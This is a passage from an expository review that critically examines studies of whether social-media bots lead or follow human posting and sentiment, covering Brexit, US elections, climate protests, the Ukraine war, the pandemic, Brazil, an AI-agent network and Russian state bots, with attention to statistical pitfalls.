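The researchers partly estimated the effect of humans on bots but did not publish it. To calculate what would have happened without bots, they needed the unexpected part of bot activity, so they regressed bot posts on past bot posts and past human posts. The coefficients on past human posts would show whether people lead bots over the previous hours, but the researchers report only how they used the residuals. Those coefficients would not show who influences whom within the same ten minutes. The obvious check for that is to repeat the analysis with human posts ordered first. The human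 response to bots in the same interval would then be zero by construction, and readers could see how much of the later response remained.

### The control for news

The working paper had no control for news. For the published article, the researchers added the story counts described earlier, and the response curves hardly changed.

That is reassuring only if the counts predict human posting well, which readers cannot check because the article shows only the new curves. Six British feeds also carry very few stories in a typical ten minutes, so the Brexit count is probably a weak measure.

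### From tweets to votes

The abstract of the 2018 working paper ended by suggesting that bots "could contribute to the vote outcomes". In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, the researchers called the effect probably marginal but possibly large enough to matter. The abstract of the published 2021 article, by Gorodnichenko and colleagues, ends instead by saying that bots "could enhance political polarization". In the conclusion, the researchers acknowledge that observational data cannot establish cause beyond reasonable doubt. They moved the vote calculation to an appendix.

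To estimate how bots affected vote shares, the researchers first calculated what each side's share of human tweets would have been on the day before the vote if the unexpected part of bot activity had been zero. They then multiplied the difference between this and the actual share by the slope of a line relating tweet shares to vote shares across British regions or American states.

| | Brexit, 2018 | Brexit, 2021 | US, 2018 | US, 2021 |
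|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side measured | Leave | Leave | Trump | Trump |
| Actual share of human tweets | 62.76% | 62.76% | 48.42% | 48.09% |
| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 60.69% | 53.89% | 54.13% |
| Vote points per point of tweet share | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Implied effect of bots on that side's vote | +1.76 | +1.12 | −3.23 | −3.62 |

The US figures are negative, so bots "helped" Clinton, but The National's *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says* reported the 3.23 points as votes for Trump. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) got the direction right and objected that the estimate rested on a single day's traffic, when pro-Clinton tweets happened to be surging.

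The Brexit figure is no more reliable. Leave won 51.9% of the vote and would still have had a majority with either 1.12 points (50.8%) or the 2018 figure of 1.76 points (just over 50%) subtracted. Both versions nevertheless say that the difference could have been large enough to influence the result.

The Brexit slope also became smaller and much less precise between versions. In 2018 it was 0.85 with a standard error of 0.04, which is remarkably precise for about a dozen regions. The 2018 plot shows Leave's share of the vote on an axis from 50% to 70%, even though it includes London, Scotland and Northern Ireland, which all voted Remain. The published plot has an axis that fits the real results and a slope of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50, though the text uses 0.54. The 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the implied effect of bots ranges from lowering Leave's share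 by one percentage point to raising it by three.

Even with a precise slope, the calculation would fail, because estimating what would have happened without bots requires a causal relation. Regions with more Leave voters produce more Leave tweets because people tweet what they already think, and this would hold even if no tweet had ever changed a vote. The correlation therefore does not show that adding Leave tweets to a region would add Leave voters. The published appendix states that the relation is not causal and uses it "for prediction".

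## One set of protest data, two opposite answers

The choice of model can matter as much as the assumption about who posts first. In March 2024, Li and colleagues released a preprint on tweets about Extinction Rebellion (XR), in which bot tone predicted human tone in three of four bursts of activity and human tone predicted bot tone in one. In November, Li and colleagues published a journal article on the same tweets, in which human tone predicted bot tone in three bursts and bot tone predicted human tone in one.

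### The four bursts

The 201,010 tweets date from 18 November to 10 December 2019. The researchers sorted them by subject with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They then looked for bursts, runs of at least two hours in which a subject's share of the tweets was more than two standard deviations above its average. Four subjects had one:

- "Football game protests": climate protesters occupied the field during the Harvard–Yale game on 23 November.
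- "Disruptive engagement": hunger strikes and stunts, such as protesters dressed as bees gluing themselves to a Liberal Democrat campaign bus.
- "Anti-XR protests": a viral tweet complained that teenagers at a climate protest had chanted abuse at the police an hour before officers confronted an attacker on London Bridge. Retweets of it and replies to it make up 70% of the tweets on this subject.
- "Politicized activism": mostly copies of one American message urging people to vote Republicans out.

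Human retweets of accounts the researchers had classed as bots made up 87% of all posts in the football burst and 86% in the "disruptive engagement" burst. A retweet copies the original's tone and always comes after it, so bots can seem to lead both human volume and human tone in those hours.

The "disruptive engagement" burst and the football burst may also be one event. The "disruptive engagement" burst was on the evening of 23 November, the day of the football game and eleven days before the bee stunt. Human retweets of bots had an average tone of −0.72 in that burst and −0.71 in the football one.

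### The two sets of results

The table lists which group's past helped to predict the other group. "Both" means that each helped to predict the other.

| Burst | Time | Tone, March (Granger tests) | Tone, November (VECM) | Volume, March | Volume, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Football game protests" | 24 Nov, 00:00–04:00 | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |
| "Disruptive engagement" | 23 Nov, 19:00–20:00 | Bots | Humans | Both | Bots |
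| "Anti-XR protests" | 29 Nov, 21:00 to 30 Nov, 04:00 | Both | Humans | Both | Both |
| "Politicized activism" | 23 Nov, 21:00–24:00 | Bots | Both | Bots | Both |

Bot volume predicted human volume in all four bursts in the March version and in three in the November version. The researchers changed their conclusion about sentiment to fit the new results. In the preprint they wrote that bots drive both the amount and the sentiment of heated discussions, and in the article that bots drive the amount but react to human sentiment.

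The reversal in tone is smaller than it looks from the counts, because only "disruptive engagement" switched outright from bots to humans. The earlier evidence for bots in that category was an F of 2.17, which the researchers marked as just significant. When they repeated the test with five other cut-offs for classing an account as a bot, F was below 1 every time.

The two versions may not disagree on "politicized activism". The preprint's human-to-bot F was 2.24, which the researchers marked as significant in their supplement but not in the main text.

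For the remaining burst, anti-XR, each group's tone predicted the other's in the preprint, while in the article human tone predicted bot tone but not the reverse. The preprint's result depended on the cut-off, though. At a CAP cut-off of 0.75 only humans led, at 0.65 both did, and at the other four cut-offs only bots did.

### What changed in the model

For the article, Li and colleagues added an error correction term and a control for news, and they measured the lead differently. Differencing can't explain the opposite answers, because the preprint differenced its series and the article's VECM also uses differences.

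The error correction term can hide one series' lead over another. Suppose bots ignore people, while human tone closes a tenth of the gap between itself and bot tone every five minutes. In a model without the gap, recent changes in bot tone help predict human tone because a rise in bot tone has just widened the gap. A VECM already includes the gap, so its coefficient on recent changes in bot tone is zero. The article's table gives one coefficient for each direction, so the gap term, which the table omits, may contain the bots' lead in tone. The printed formula doesn't settle this because it defines the gap as the difference between the main series and the control variables, not between bots and humans.

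The news control, retweets of eleven news organisations, should weaken any lead that bots have only because they react to headlines faster than people do. But ten of the eleven are British, so the control is probably weak for the American message in "politicized activism" and for the football burst, which concerned an American game and ran from midnight to four in the morning, apparently British time. The control is also an unlikely explanation for the anti-XR burst, because removing shared news should have cut the bots' lead in volume as well, and that lead survived.

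How the lead is measured matters because the F-test in the preprint covers all six or seven past values together, whatever their signs. If a rise in bot tone is followed by a rise in human tone after five minutes and an equal fall after ten, the F-test can detect a strong link, but a single coefficient that sums over the half hour would be close to zero.

Either the error correction term or the new measure seems capable of erasing the bots' lead in tone, and the published results don't separate their effects. Refitting the model with one change at a time would separate them. The researchers said they would put their code and anonymised data online, so other people could do this.

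### Warning signs in both versions

The bursts are very short for these tests. According to the times in the preprint, "disruptive engagement" lasted one hour, or 12 five-minute intervals. With seven lags of each series, the model has 15 parameters, but differencing and lagging leave only four rows of data, too few to estimate them. If the times mark the start of each hour, the burst lasted two hours and there are 16 rows. F would then have to exceed 236 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers report an F of 15.6 for bot volume and mark it as significant at 0.1%, so they must have used more data than the burst contains or fewer lags than they state.

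The significance marks don't fit the other bursts either. With six lags, F must be at least 2.8 to pass at the 1% level, however long the series, but the researchers marked 2.54 and 2.77 as passing. They may have used a chi-squared version of the test, which finds significance too easily in short series. By the ordinary F tables and the stated hours, bot tone predicts human tone in two bursts and human tone predicts bot tone in one. For volume, bots predict humans in two bursts and humans predict bots in two, so the bots no longer have a general lead.

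Li and colleagues also chose these hours because activity was unusually high. Such periods always include a steep rise and usually a steep fall, and the two groups rise and fall together because the subject is going viral. Whichever group starts to rise a few minutes earlier will seem to lead. Three of the four bursts fall within nine hours on one night, so they are hardly independent repetitions.

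Some of the article's coefficients are hard to believe. The significant ones for the effect of bot volume on human volume range from 0.54 to 57.89. If they measure human posts per extra bot post, they can be converted into percentages using the number of posts in each burst. A 10% rise in bot posts would then go with a rise in human posts of 3% in "politicized activism", 14% in the anti-XR burst and 79% in "disruptive engagement", the burst with the fewest intervals. The figure for the Brexit tweets was 1.7%.

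The tone coefficients in "politicized activism" are 5.09 from bots to humans and 4.12 from humans to bots. With those values, a rise of 0.01 in bot tone would raise human tone by 0.05, which would raise bot tone by 0.21, which would raise human tone by 1.07 on a scale only two points wide. Unless other terms in the model cancel this out, the estimates are unstable.

The study used a Wald test, which checks whether the two coefficients differ, to decide which side had more impact. For volume, the units inflate the bots' coefficient relative to the people's, as they did with the Brexit multipliers. If people post 70 times per interval and bots 10 times, equal influence in percentage terms makes the bots' coefficient about fifty times as large as the people's.

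Tone is measured on the same scale for both groups, which makes the comparison fairer, and the two directions don't differ significantly in any burst. The anti-XR burst comes closest, with a Wald statistic of 3.66. The researchers report a p-value of 0.048, but 3.66 is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level and corresponds to about 0.056. The coefficient from humans to bots in that burst is also negative (−0.65). Bots became more positive after people became more negative, which doesn't fit the idea that bots echo the public mood.

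The article also reports the lag inconsistently, as 20 minutes in the heading of the results table and 30 minutes in the note beneath it.

The most stable result is that bot volume predicted human volume in "disruptive engagement" and "politicized activism", which held in both versions and at all six cut-offs in the preprint. The "disruptive engagement" burst may be too short for a proper test, but it is plausible that bot volume led human volume, because 86% of the posts in that burst and 60% in the other were humans retweeting accounts classed as bots. These retweets mean that people passed the posts on, which is a much weaker claim than that bots changed how people felt.

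### People who replied to bots

The titles of both versions state that bots worsen activists' sentiment ("sour" in the preprint, "spoil" in the article). Li and colleagues based that claim on a separate test. They compared tweets about the protests by 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with those by 184 similar people who had not, in the 30 days before and after the first contact.

They chose the 184 by similarity on ten profile figures, such as the number of followers, likes and lifetime tweets. The printed formula adds up the squared differences without putting the figures on a common scale, so a gap of 1,000 likes would count for far more than any gap in the ratio of followers to accounts followed. None of the ten figures measures tone or political views.

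The method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the before-after change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group. The preprint's simplest model gives these average tones:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to or quoted a bot | −0.022 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Matched users | −0.121 | −0.026 | +0.095 |
| Estimated effect of contact | | | −0.112 |

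The people who had contact with bots barely changed. About 85% of the estimated effect comes from the matched users becoming less negative. The method counts all of this change toward the effect because it assumes that the exposed people would have improved by the same amount if they had never replied to a bot. But the exposed people were already close to neutral, and the matched users rose to about the same level. Perhaps the matched users had been in an unusually bad mood and recovered from it.

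Li and colleagues report the strongest negative effect among people who were neutral about the protests. In the preprint, neutral people who had contact with bots became slightly more positive, from −0.044 to −0.013. The negative effect appears because the matched neutral users rose much more, from −0.041 to +0.226. The two groups together included only about 54 neutral people.

The method requires the two groups to have been moving in parallel before the contact. The researchers checked this and found no significant difference for tone (p = 0.076) or posting (p = 0.967), though the tone result is weak reassurance.

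Matching users on their earlier tone to correct for unequal starting points can bias the results. In simulations by Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, matching on earlier outcomes produced false effects, because people picked during an unusual spell tend to drift back to their normal level afterwards. According to *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022), such matching also introduces bias when the groups' trends were already parallel.

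The tone figures may partly reflect how often people tweeted. The posting model includes days on which a person tweeted nothing, and the tone model has the same number of daily observations, 17,598, so it seems to include those days too, presumably scored as zero, or neutral. If so, the tone scores of someone who started tweeting more often would move away from zero even if the tone of their tweets didn't change.

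The result for posting depends on the type of bot. Botometer scores accounts separately for "astroturf", meaning political bots that pose as ordinary supporters. After contact with an astroturf bot, people went from about 0.7 to 1.1 tweets a day about the protests, while matched users fell from 1.9 to 1.5, a relative rise of 92%. The rise shrinks to 40% with a CAP cut-off of 0.70 and to a statistically insignificant 8% with 0.75. If bots were the cause, stricter labels should make the effect clearer, though they also leave fewer people to study. Contact with other kinds of bots was associated with less posting, but not significantly at the 0.65 cut-off.

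A more basic problem is that people choose whether to reply. Suppose a woman reads about the hunger strikes on Monday, starts tweeting about them on Tuesday, and that evening argues with an account that happens to be a bot. She posts more after the contact, and her tone probably becomes more negative, but the news caused both changes. The day of first contact is always one when the person was engaged enough to answer a stranger. The midpoint of a matched user's 60 days isn't tied to engagement in this way, and matching on follower counts can't correct for that.

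The matched users had probably seen bots as well, since accounts classed as bots were the source of half of all retweets in the data. The test therefore compares people who answered bots with people who mostly saw them and didn't answer, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a platform deleted the bots. A better comparison group would be people who had replied to a human account making the same point. If their tone changed just as much, the cause would be arguing about the protests, whether with a bot or a human.

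Support for the protests did not detectably change. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 score each person's support from their tweets before and after the contact, and the two sets of scores had almost the same distribution (p = 0.86). Among people who had contact with bots, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% changed sides, compared with 10% and 6% of the matched users. With groups this small, a difference of less than about five percentage points in the share changing sides could not be distinguished from chance, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one. The preprint's regression of support on contact is uninformative because most of its before-after coefficients are 0.000, as they would be if the researchers had used one score per person for every day.

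The same researchers later tried to get around self-selection in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026), which studied Black Lives Matter tweets from 7 and 8 June 2020, just after the largest day of protest. For each of 3,291 people, they counted the links between bots and that person's contacts, leaving out the person's own links to bots. By September, people whose contacts had more links to bots saw a larger drop in the share of their human contacts who were connected to each other. The drop was concentrated among supporters of the movement.

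This makes the choice less direct but doesn't remove it, because the contacts also chose whom to retweet, and people tend to pick contacts who resemble them. The models control for the size of a person's network in May, before the protests, but not at the peak. The count of bot links may therefore partly measure how much the person's network grew during the protests, and a network that grows quickly around one event can be expected to shrink afterward.

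## Hourly and daily data from the Ukraine war, the pandemic and Brazil

The Brexit and protest studies used intervals of ten and five minutes. Most other two-way studies use hours or days, so a bot's post and a quick reply usually fall in the same interval. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers handle these same-interval effects.

### Ukraine: tone

*#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* covers 5.2 million tweets from 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's invasion, to 8 March. Every tweet had a hashtag such as #IStandWithUkraine or #SupportRussia. About 90% of the accounts mostly used pro-Ukrainian hashtags and 7% mostly used pro-Russian ones. Botometer limits how many accounts a researcher can check, so the researchers scored a random 26.5% of the accounts that had tweeted in English.

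For tone, they built two hourly series. One is the average CAP of the accounts that posted, a stand-in for bot activity. The other is the average tone of the posts, with each post weighted by one minus its account's CAP. They dropped the first 50 hours, which had few tweets, and removed a straight-line trend from the CAP series and the daily cycle from both. They then correlated the two series at lags of up to 12 hours in both directions.

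The series were positively correlated, with a p-value of 0.000376. If that comes from the standard test on the remaining 286 hours, the correlation is about 0.21, so each series accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The p-value is also smaller than it should be, because neighbouring hours are not independent.

The correlation held whichever series came first. The researchers write in the results that bots may have had no overall effect on human tone, but in the conclusion they write that bot activity and sentiment affect each other.

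Lagged correlations can't distinguish between these readings because, unlike a Granger test, they ignore each series' own past. Suppose the two series have a correlation of 0.2 within the same hour, neither influences the other later, and 80% of any unusual value in either carries over to the next hour. Bot activity then has a correlation of 0.16 with human tone an hour later, and human tone has the same correlation with bot activity an hour later, so a shared shock would produce a link in both directions.

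The average CAP also reflects bots' share of activity rather than their volume, so measured "bot activity" can rise when bots post more or when people post less, for example while they sleep or watch a speech.

The researchers also calculated the daily cycle from the whole period. Like fitting a trend line, this lets later posts affect earlier figures. *'Congratulations, morons'* (2025), which tests whether toxic language in one camp precedes toxic language in another, avoids this by estimating the trend and cycles at each point from the preceding month only. That requires a month of earlier data, which a study of the first fortnight of a war doesn't have.

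### The bot score on both sides

Weighting posts by one minus the CAP puts the same score into both series. Bot posts are only turned down, not removed, so some of their tone remains in the "human" figure. Suppose people have a CAP of 0.2 and a neutral tone, and bots have a CAP of 0.8 and a tone of +0.5. In the second hour, bots post more and people post less, but nobody's tone changes:

| | First hour | Second hour |
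|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 60 | 40 |
| Bot posts | 40 | 60 |
| Average CAP | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Weighted "human" tone | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The "human" tone doubles because more of it now comes from bots. If bots were more positive than people in those two weeks, this would create a positive correlation like the one the researchers found. Because bot activity persists from hour to hour, the correlation would appear at lags in both directions.

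The leak is probably larger in the real data than in this example, because few accounts score near the extremes. The average CAP was 0.42 for pro-Russian accounts and 0.43 for pro-Ukrainian ones, so a typical account counted for a little over half its full weight, whether or not it was a bot. Botometer's English-language scores also depend partly on how an account writes, so tone may directly affect the score.

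A safer design would measure human tone only from accounts with very low bot scores and check whether the correlation holds. It would still miss well-disguised bots, but a rise in bot posting could no longer change the human figure by itself.

### Ukraine: words

The researchers ran Granger tests on vocabulary. They used LIWC, a program that calculates what share of a text's words falls into categories such as "angst" or "work". For each hour, they averaged these shares, along with Botometer's scores for six types of bot. They tested whether the previous 12 hours of bot scores improved the forecast of each category, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

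The clearest result linked "self-declared" bots, one of the six types, with the "work" category, whose most common words in these tweets included "president" and "governments" (p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁸). The largest coefficient was at a lag of five hours. Words of fear and worry followed higher bot scores, with a main lag of seven hours.

With 336 hours and 12 lags, a p-value that small means that past bot scores reduced the unexplained variation in "work" words by roughly 30%. Shared news produced about the same reduction in the earlier worked example, in which bots had no influence on people.

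The timing also suggests a shared cause, such as a daily cycle or a common reaction to the news. Fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots and "other" bots all had their main effect on "work" words after five hours and on "angst" words after seven. Accounts run by different people for different purposes are unlikely to all take the same time to change what people talk about. The researchers removed the daily cycle before studying tone, but they don't describe doing so for the word series, which also include the 50 hours they had dropped earlier.

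They report no tests in the other direction, from words to bots, so a finding that bots lead can't be distinguished from feedback. The word series also cover all English tweets, including those by bots, so a bot network that posts about presidents all afternoon raises the share of such words by itself. The test therefore shows whether bots predict the conversation as a whole, including their own tweets.

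Words about motion also rose after bot scores did, and the researchers suggest that bots could therefore be influencing people's decisions about whether to flee their homes. But a count of words in English-language tweets provides no evidence about those decisions.

### Ukraine: who repeats whom

The third method ignores tone and measures how far one group's wording can be predicted from what another group wrote earlier. It uses a quantity called cross-entropy, estimated as:

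h(T‖S) = N_T × log₂ N_S ÷ (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + …)

T is the target group's text, with N_T words, and S is the source group's text, with N_S words. For each position in the target's text, Λ is the length of the shortest run of words starting there that the source had not already written. If the target often repeats the source's phrases, the runs are long and the cross-entropy is low. For a source with a million words, log₂ N_S is about 20, so the cross-entropy is about 5 bits per word if the average run is four words and 4 bits if it is five.

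The researchers divided each figure by the target's total across all source groups, did the same with source and target swapped, and took the difference to get the net flow between each pair of groups. To test for significance, they shuffled the tweets' group labels and recalculated the flows.

Pro-Russian accounts classed as non-bots had the largest outward flows, which reached both pro-Ukrainian and neutral groups. Pro-Ukrainian non-bots had no significant outward flows but received some from pro-Ukrainian bots. The researchers conclude that bot-like accounts somewhat influence other bot-like accounts but do not generally influence people.

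This measure has the advantage of keeping the order of the posts without needing hourly averages, but it treats all repetition, including retweets, as influence. A Ukrainian supporter who quotes a Russian claim to rebut it counts as influenced by it, and so does someone who copies a news headline an hour after another account does.

The labels also leave doubt about who the influential "non-bots" were. The researchers classed an account as a bot if it scored above 0.43 on any of the six types, and this labelled 54% of the scored accounts as bots. They note that a non-bot account may still be harmful and may not be run by a person. For example, a troll paid to write pro-Russian posts by hand would count as a pro-Russian non-bot.

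### The early pandemic, hour by hour

Zhao and Zhang (2023), in *Time Change in Agenda Setting*, studied volume and included the news media as a third group. Agenda-setting is the theory that the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. They collected 205,625 English tweets containing "coronavirus" from 26 January to 1 February 2020 and divided them into 168 hourly periods. They counted accounts that scored above 3 out of 5 on Botometer as bots. These made up 17% of accounts and wrote 13% of the tweets.

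They fitted a VAR with eight lags and ran Granger tests between each pair of groups:

| Whose past posts | Whose later posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Public | 0.0055 |
| Bots | Public | 0.0256 |
| Media | Bots | 0.0276 |
| Public | Bots | 0.1291 |
| Bots | Media | 0.2540 |
| Public | Media | 0.2567 |

At the usual 5% threshold, media lead bots, and both lead the public. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, the threshold falls to 0.0083 and only the media's lead over the public remains significant. The test statistic is 17.5 for bots leading the public and 12.5 for the public leading bots, with a 5% critical value of 15.5, so the two results differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

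Zhao and Zhang also report that the public's response to bots peaked after one hour and lasted nine, whereas its response to the media peaked after 12 hours and lasted 24. The one-hour peak seems to come from the order of the variables. In their breakdown of what moves public posting, bots account for 18.3% in the first period and the media for exactly zero. The Cholesky method gives an exact zero to any group placed below the public in the order, so bots must have been above the public and the media below it. The first period is then the hour of the jump itself. If the public had come first, bots' first-period figure would also have been zero, and the public would have accounted for 18.3% of the movement in bot posting.

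They then fitted a second model without bots, in which the media's effect on the public peaked after two hours instead of 12, and inferred that bots probably slowed the media's influence. But the second model had two lags and the first had eight, and the number of lags affects when a response can peak. Running both models with the same lags would show whether the bots made any difference.

The article describes no adjustment for time of day. If news accounts started posting before the public each morning of the single week studied, that pattern could produce much of the media's lead, as in the earlier example of bots on a timetable.

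The results were more mixed when the researchers sorted the tweets by keyword into 21 subjects. They found 32 significant leads across 18 of the subjects. They ran 126 tests, six directions for each subject, and about six would pass by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 32. The public led bots or the media on patients and residents, donations, prayers, and disruption to daily life. Bots tended to lead on concrete subjects and the media on abstract ones.

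In an earlier study, *Issue Shifting and Attribute Salience* (2022), Zhao and Zhang found a similar mixture in the trade dispute between China and the United States. Bots led the public in how much attention the dispute received. In how people described it, sometimes bots led, sometimes the public led, and sometimes each influenced the other. Bots also led the media in negative tone.

That last result is a problem for studies that use news to control for outside events. *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 1.66 million tweets with 50,356 news stories from March to May 2020 and found that the topics bots promoted predicted later coverage in partisan outlets. News stories may therefore carry some of the bots' influence, just as retweets of news outlets could in the climate-protest study. In the one-week data, bots did not predict how much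 media accounts posted, but those data don't measure which subjects the accounts chose.

### Vaccines and Chinese city outbreaks

*Could Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement Shape Humans' Sentiment on COVID-19 Vaccine Discussion* (2022) used 142,883 tweets from three 60-day periods, each starting with a major news event: the US authorization of the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, Austria's suspension of AstraZeneca vaccinations in March 2021, and reports in June 2021 that the Delta variant had spread worldwide. A neural network classified the tweets as positive or negative, and the researchers compared how many of each bots and people posted.

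All the series had unit roots, so the researchers tested 12 pairs of bot and human series for cointegration. Three pairs were cointegrated at the 10% level, and the researchers ran Granger tests on those. In the first period, positive bot tweets and positive human tweets predicted each other. In the second, positive bot tweets predicted positive human tweets but not the reverse, and in the third the same was true of negative tweets.

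Cointegrated series always have a lead in at least one direction, so this procedure had already ruled out the possibility that neither series leads the other. The data seem to be daily, which gives 60 points per period. The tests include no measure of news, even though the researchers chose the periods for their news. The series are counts, so, like the Brexit ones, they mix tone with volume.

The researchers suggest using bots to spread correct health information when other channels fail. This might help, but these tests don't show that it would.

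In *Network distribution and sentiment interaction* (2023), Cai, Luo and colleagues examined posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, during Covid outbreaks in two cities. Their main dataset has 144,314 posts from 49 days in spring 2022, and they used a second, with 185,782 posts from the previous winter, as a check. As mentioned earlier, this study found that bot sentiment and human sentiment each predicted the other.

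Two other findings make it harder to conclude that bots were in control. Bots passed on more negative sentiment than positive, but they were worse than people at spreading negative sentiment through the network.

An earlier Weibo study, *Interactive Sentimental Influence Mechanism of Social Bots During an Emergency Event* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2021), used a VAR to compare the sentiment of bots, opinion leaders and ordinary users after an incident at Renji Hospital in Shanghai. At the outbreak, bots amplified the opinion leaders' effect on ordinary users. Later, ordinary users' sentiment affected both bots and opinion leaders. As interest declined, the three groups became largely independent of one another.

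Bots plausibly matter most early on, before people have settled views. But the final stage of any online event has fewer posts, so the average tone is noisier and a real lead is harder to detect. A finding that bot and human sentiment are independent at that stage may only reflect too little data.

### Brazil: a flat bot tone

Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, covered a much longer period, using more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. They scored the sentiment of each Portuguese tweet with a word list and averaged the scores by day for bots and for people. To see how much the results depended on which accounts were labelled as bots, they repeated this with three cut-offs on BotometerLite, a faster version of Botometer.

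At cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7, bot tone stayed nearly flat while human tone swung with elections and controversies. This is evidence against bot tone driving those swings. At 0.9, bot tone had larger spikes than human tone. Bal and Pacheco suggest that the accounts most likely to be bots may be more aggressive. The spikes could also be noise, because a stricter cut-off leaves fewer tweets to average.

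The Brazil study did not test whether bots or humans moved first. Its smoothed curves can't show this either, because each point is an average over 14 days centred on that date. The curves therefore start to respond to the election of 28 October 2018 about a week before it happened.

Bots could have affected human tone even if their own tone stayed flat. If bots posted equally negative messages every day for four years, human tone might have been more negative throughout than it would have been without them. A time-series test would miss this because it detects the effects of changes.

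### A network with no people

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents post. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analysed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from late January to early May 2026 to see whether the tone of posts on one day spreads to comments the next day.

The average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.550 with the average tone of comments from the same day and 0.540 with that of comments from the next day. The researchers shuffled the order of the days and found that the next-day correlation was not unusually high by comparison (p = 0.581). They conclude that there is little evidence of delayed spread.

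That test is strict, because an influence can last overnight without being stronger on the second day. But the high next-day correlation isn't evidence of influence. If the tone of the whole site drifts slowly, with 98% of any unusual tone remaining the next day, a same-day correlation of 0.55 gives a next-day correlation of 0.54 even if no post affects a later comment.

Individual replies are more informative than daily averages, which can't separate agents matching the tone of what they answer from a general drift in tone. When an agent replied to something negative, the reply was negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.7% when the researchers paired the same replies with randomly chosen posts and comments. So agents do partly match the tone of what they answer, although more than half of their replies to negative content were neutral. Researchers studying bots and people would similarly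 learn more by linking each reply to the post it answers than by correlating two daily averages.

### Subject or method

The table compares the studies. A dash means that the study's abstract doesn't give the detail.

| Study | Platform and subject | Interval | Controls | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine*, tone | Twitter, Ukraine war | Hour | Trend, daily cycle | Both |
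| The same study, words | Twitter, Ukraine war | Hour | None described | Bots lead; no reverse test reported |
| The same study, repeated phrases | Twitter, Ukraine war | None; uses order of posts | None described | Pro-Russian non-bots lead |
| Zhao and Zhang (2023) | Twitter, coronavirus | Hour | Media accounts' posts | Bots lead overall; public leads on some subjects |
| Zhao and Zhang (2022) | Social media, China–US trade dispute | – | Media accounts' posts | Bots, public or both, by aspect |
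| *Could Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement Shape Humans’ Sentiment on COVID-19 Vaccine Discussion* | Twitter, vaccines | Apparently day | Unit-root and cointegration tests | Both, then bots |
| Cai and colleagues | Weibo, two city outbreaks | – | – | Both |
| Ma and colleagues | Weibo, hospital incident | – | Opinion leaders' sentiment | Bots amplify, then users lead, then neither |
| Bal and Pacheco | Twitter, Brazilian politics | Day | None; 14-day smoothing | Not tested |
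| Ben chaabane and colleagues | Moltbook, AI agents only | Day | None in the daily test | No extra next-day link |

Some of the evidence suggests that whether bots or people lead depends on the subject. The two agenda-setting studies and the hospital study each used a single method and found different directions for different subjects or stages. It makes sense that bots would lead on subjects their operators are pushing and people would lead when they write about their own lives. But dividing the data this way leaves fewer posts in each group, so a study would have to compare the sizes of the leads, not just which ones are statistically significant.

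There is stronger evidence that the choice of method affects the results. Three methods applied to the same Ukraine tweets gave different answers about which group drove the other ("both", "bots" and "non-bots"). In Brazil, changing the cut-off reversed which group's tone was more volatile, and in the climate-protest data, changing the model reversed which group led in tone. In the one-week coronavirus data, the order of the variables determined whether same-hour changes were attributed to bots or to the public.

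These tests don't always show one group leading the other. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) ran two-way Granger tests on about three months of daily downloads for each of 6,620 software packages. Past human downloads predicted later human downloads, but in general bot and human downloads did not predict each other. Fitting a VAR to daily data therefore doesn't by itself produce apparent feedback between bots and people. News is an obvious candidate for what links the two groups in online discussions, because both react to it, whereas automated downloads mostly run regardless of what is happening.

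None of the studies in the table controls for news from outside the platform. The most useful next step would be to study all of these topics with the same bot labels, time interval and model, plus a measure of outside news, to see whether the direction still differs between topics.

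## Whether state-run accounts lead or follow

Governments that run bots have a reason to watch the public first, since they want to answer their critics when the critics are loudest. The strongest evidence that people drive bots comes from Russia. In *Why Botter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) found that pro-government bots on Russian Twitter increased their posting more in response to the opposition's tweets than to street protests.

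### Russian bots and the opposition

The researchers collected about 32 million Russian-language tweets about Russian politics, posted by 1.4 million accounts from 2015 to 2018. They identified bots with a detector trained on hand-labelled Russian accounts. They didn't use Botometer because it scores an account as it stands on the day of the check, which is little use for tweets several years old. The detector ran four classifiers on each of ten samples of the labelled accounts, and counted an account as a bot only if all four classified it as one in most of the samples.

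This strict rule misses bots good enough to fool the human labellers, but it keeps enthusiastic humans out of the bot group. A second classifier sorted the bots by political side: 27% were pro-government, 24% seemed friendly to the opposition, and the rest were neutral. The study uses 1,516 bots that the classifier placed on the government's side with high confidence, which posted over a million of the tweets.

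The researchers then looked for two kinds of day:

- **Street protest:** at least 1,000 people demonstrated. The dates come from a database that software builds from news reports, which the researchers checked and extended by hand.
- **Online surge:** 15 opposition accounts together posted at least five times as many tweets as on a median day in the surrounding two months. The accounts included the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky and the independent channel TV Rain, according to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Detail Use of Bots to Quash Russian Opposition, Cheerlead for Putin*.

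There were 24 days with an online surge, and only two of them were also protest days, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately. For bot i on day t, the model is:

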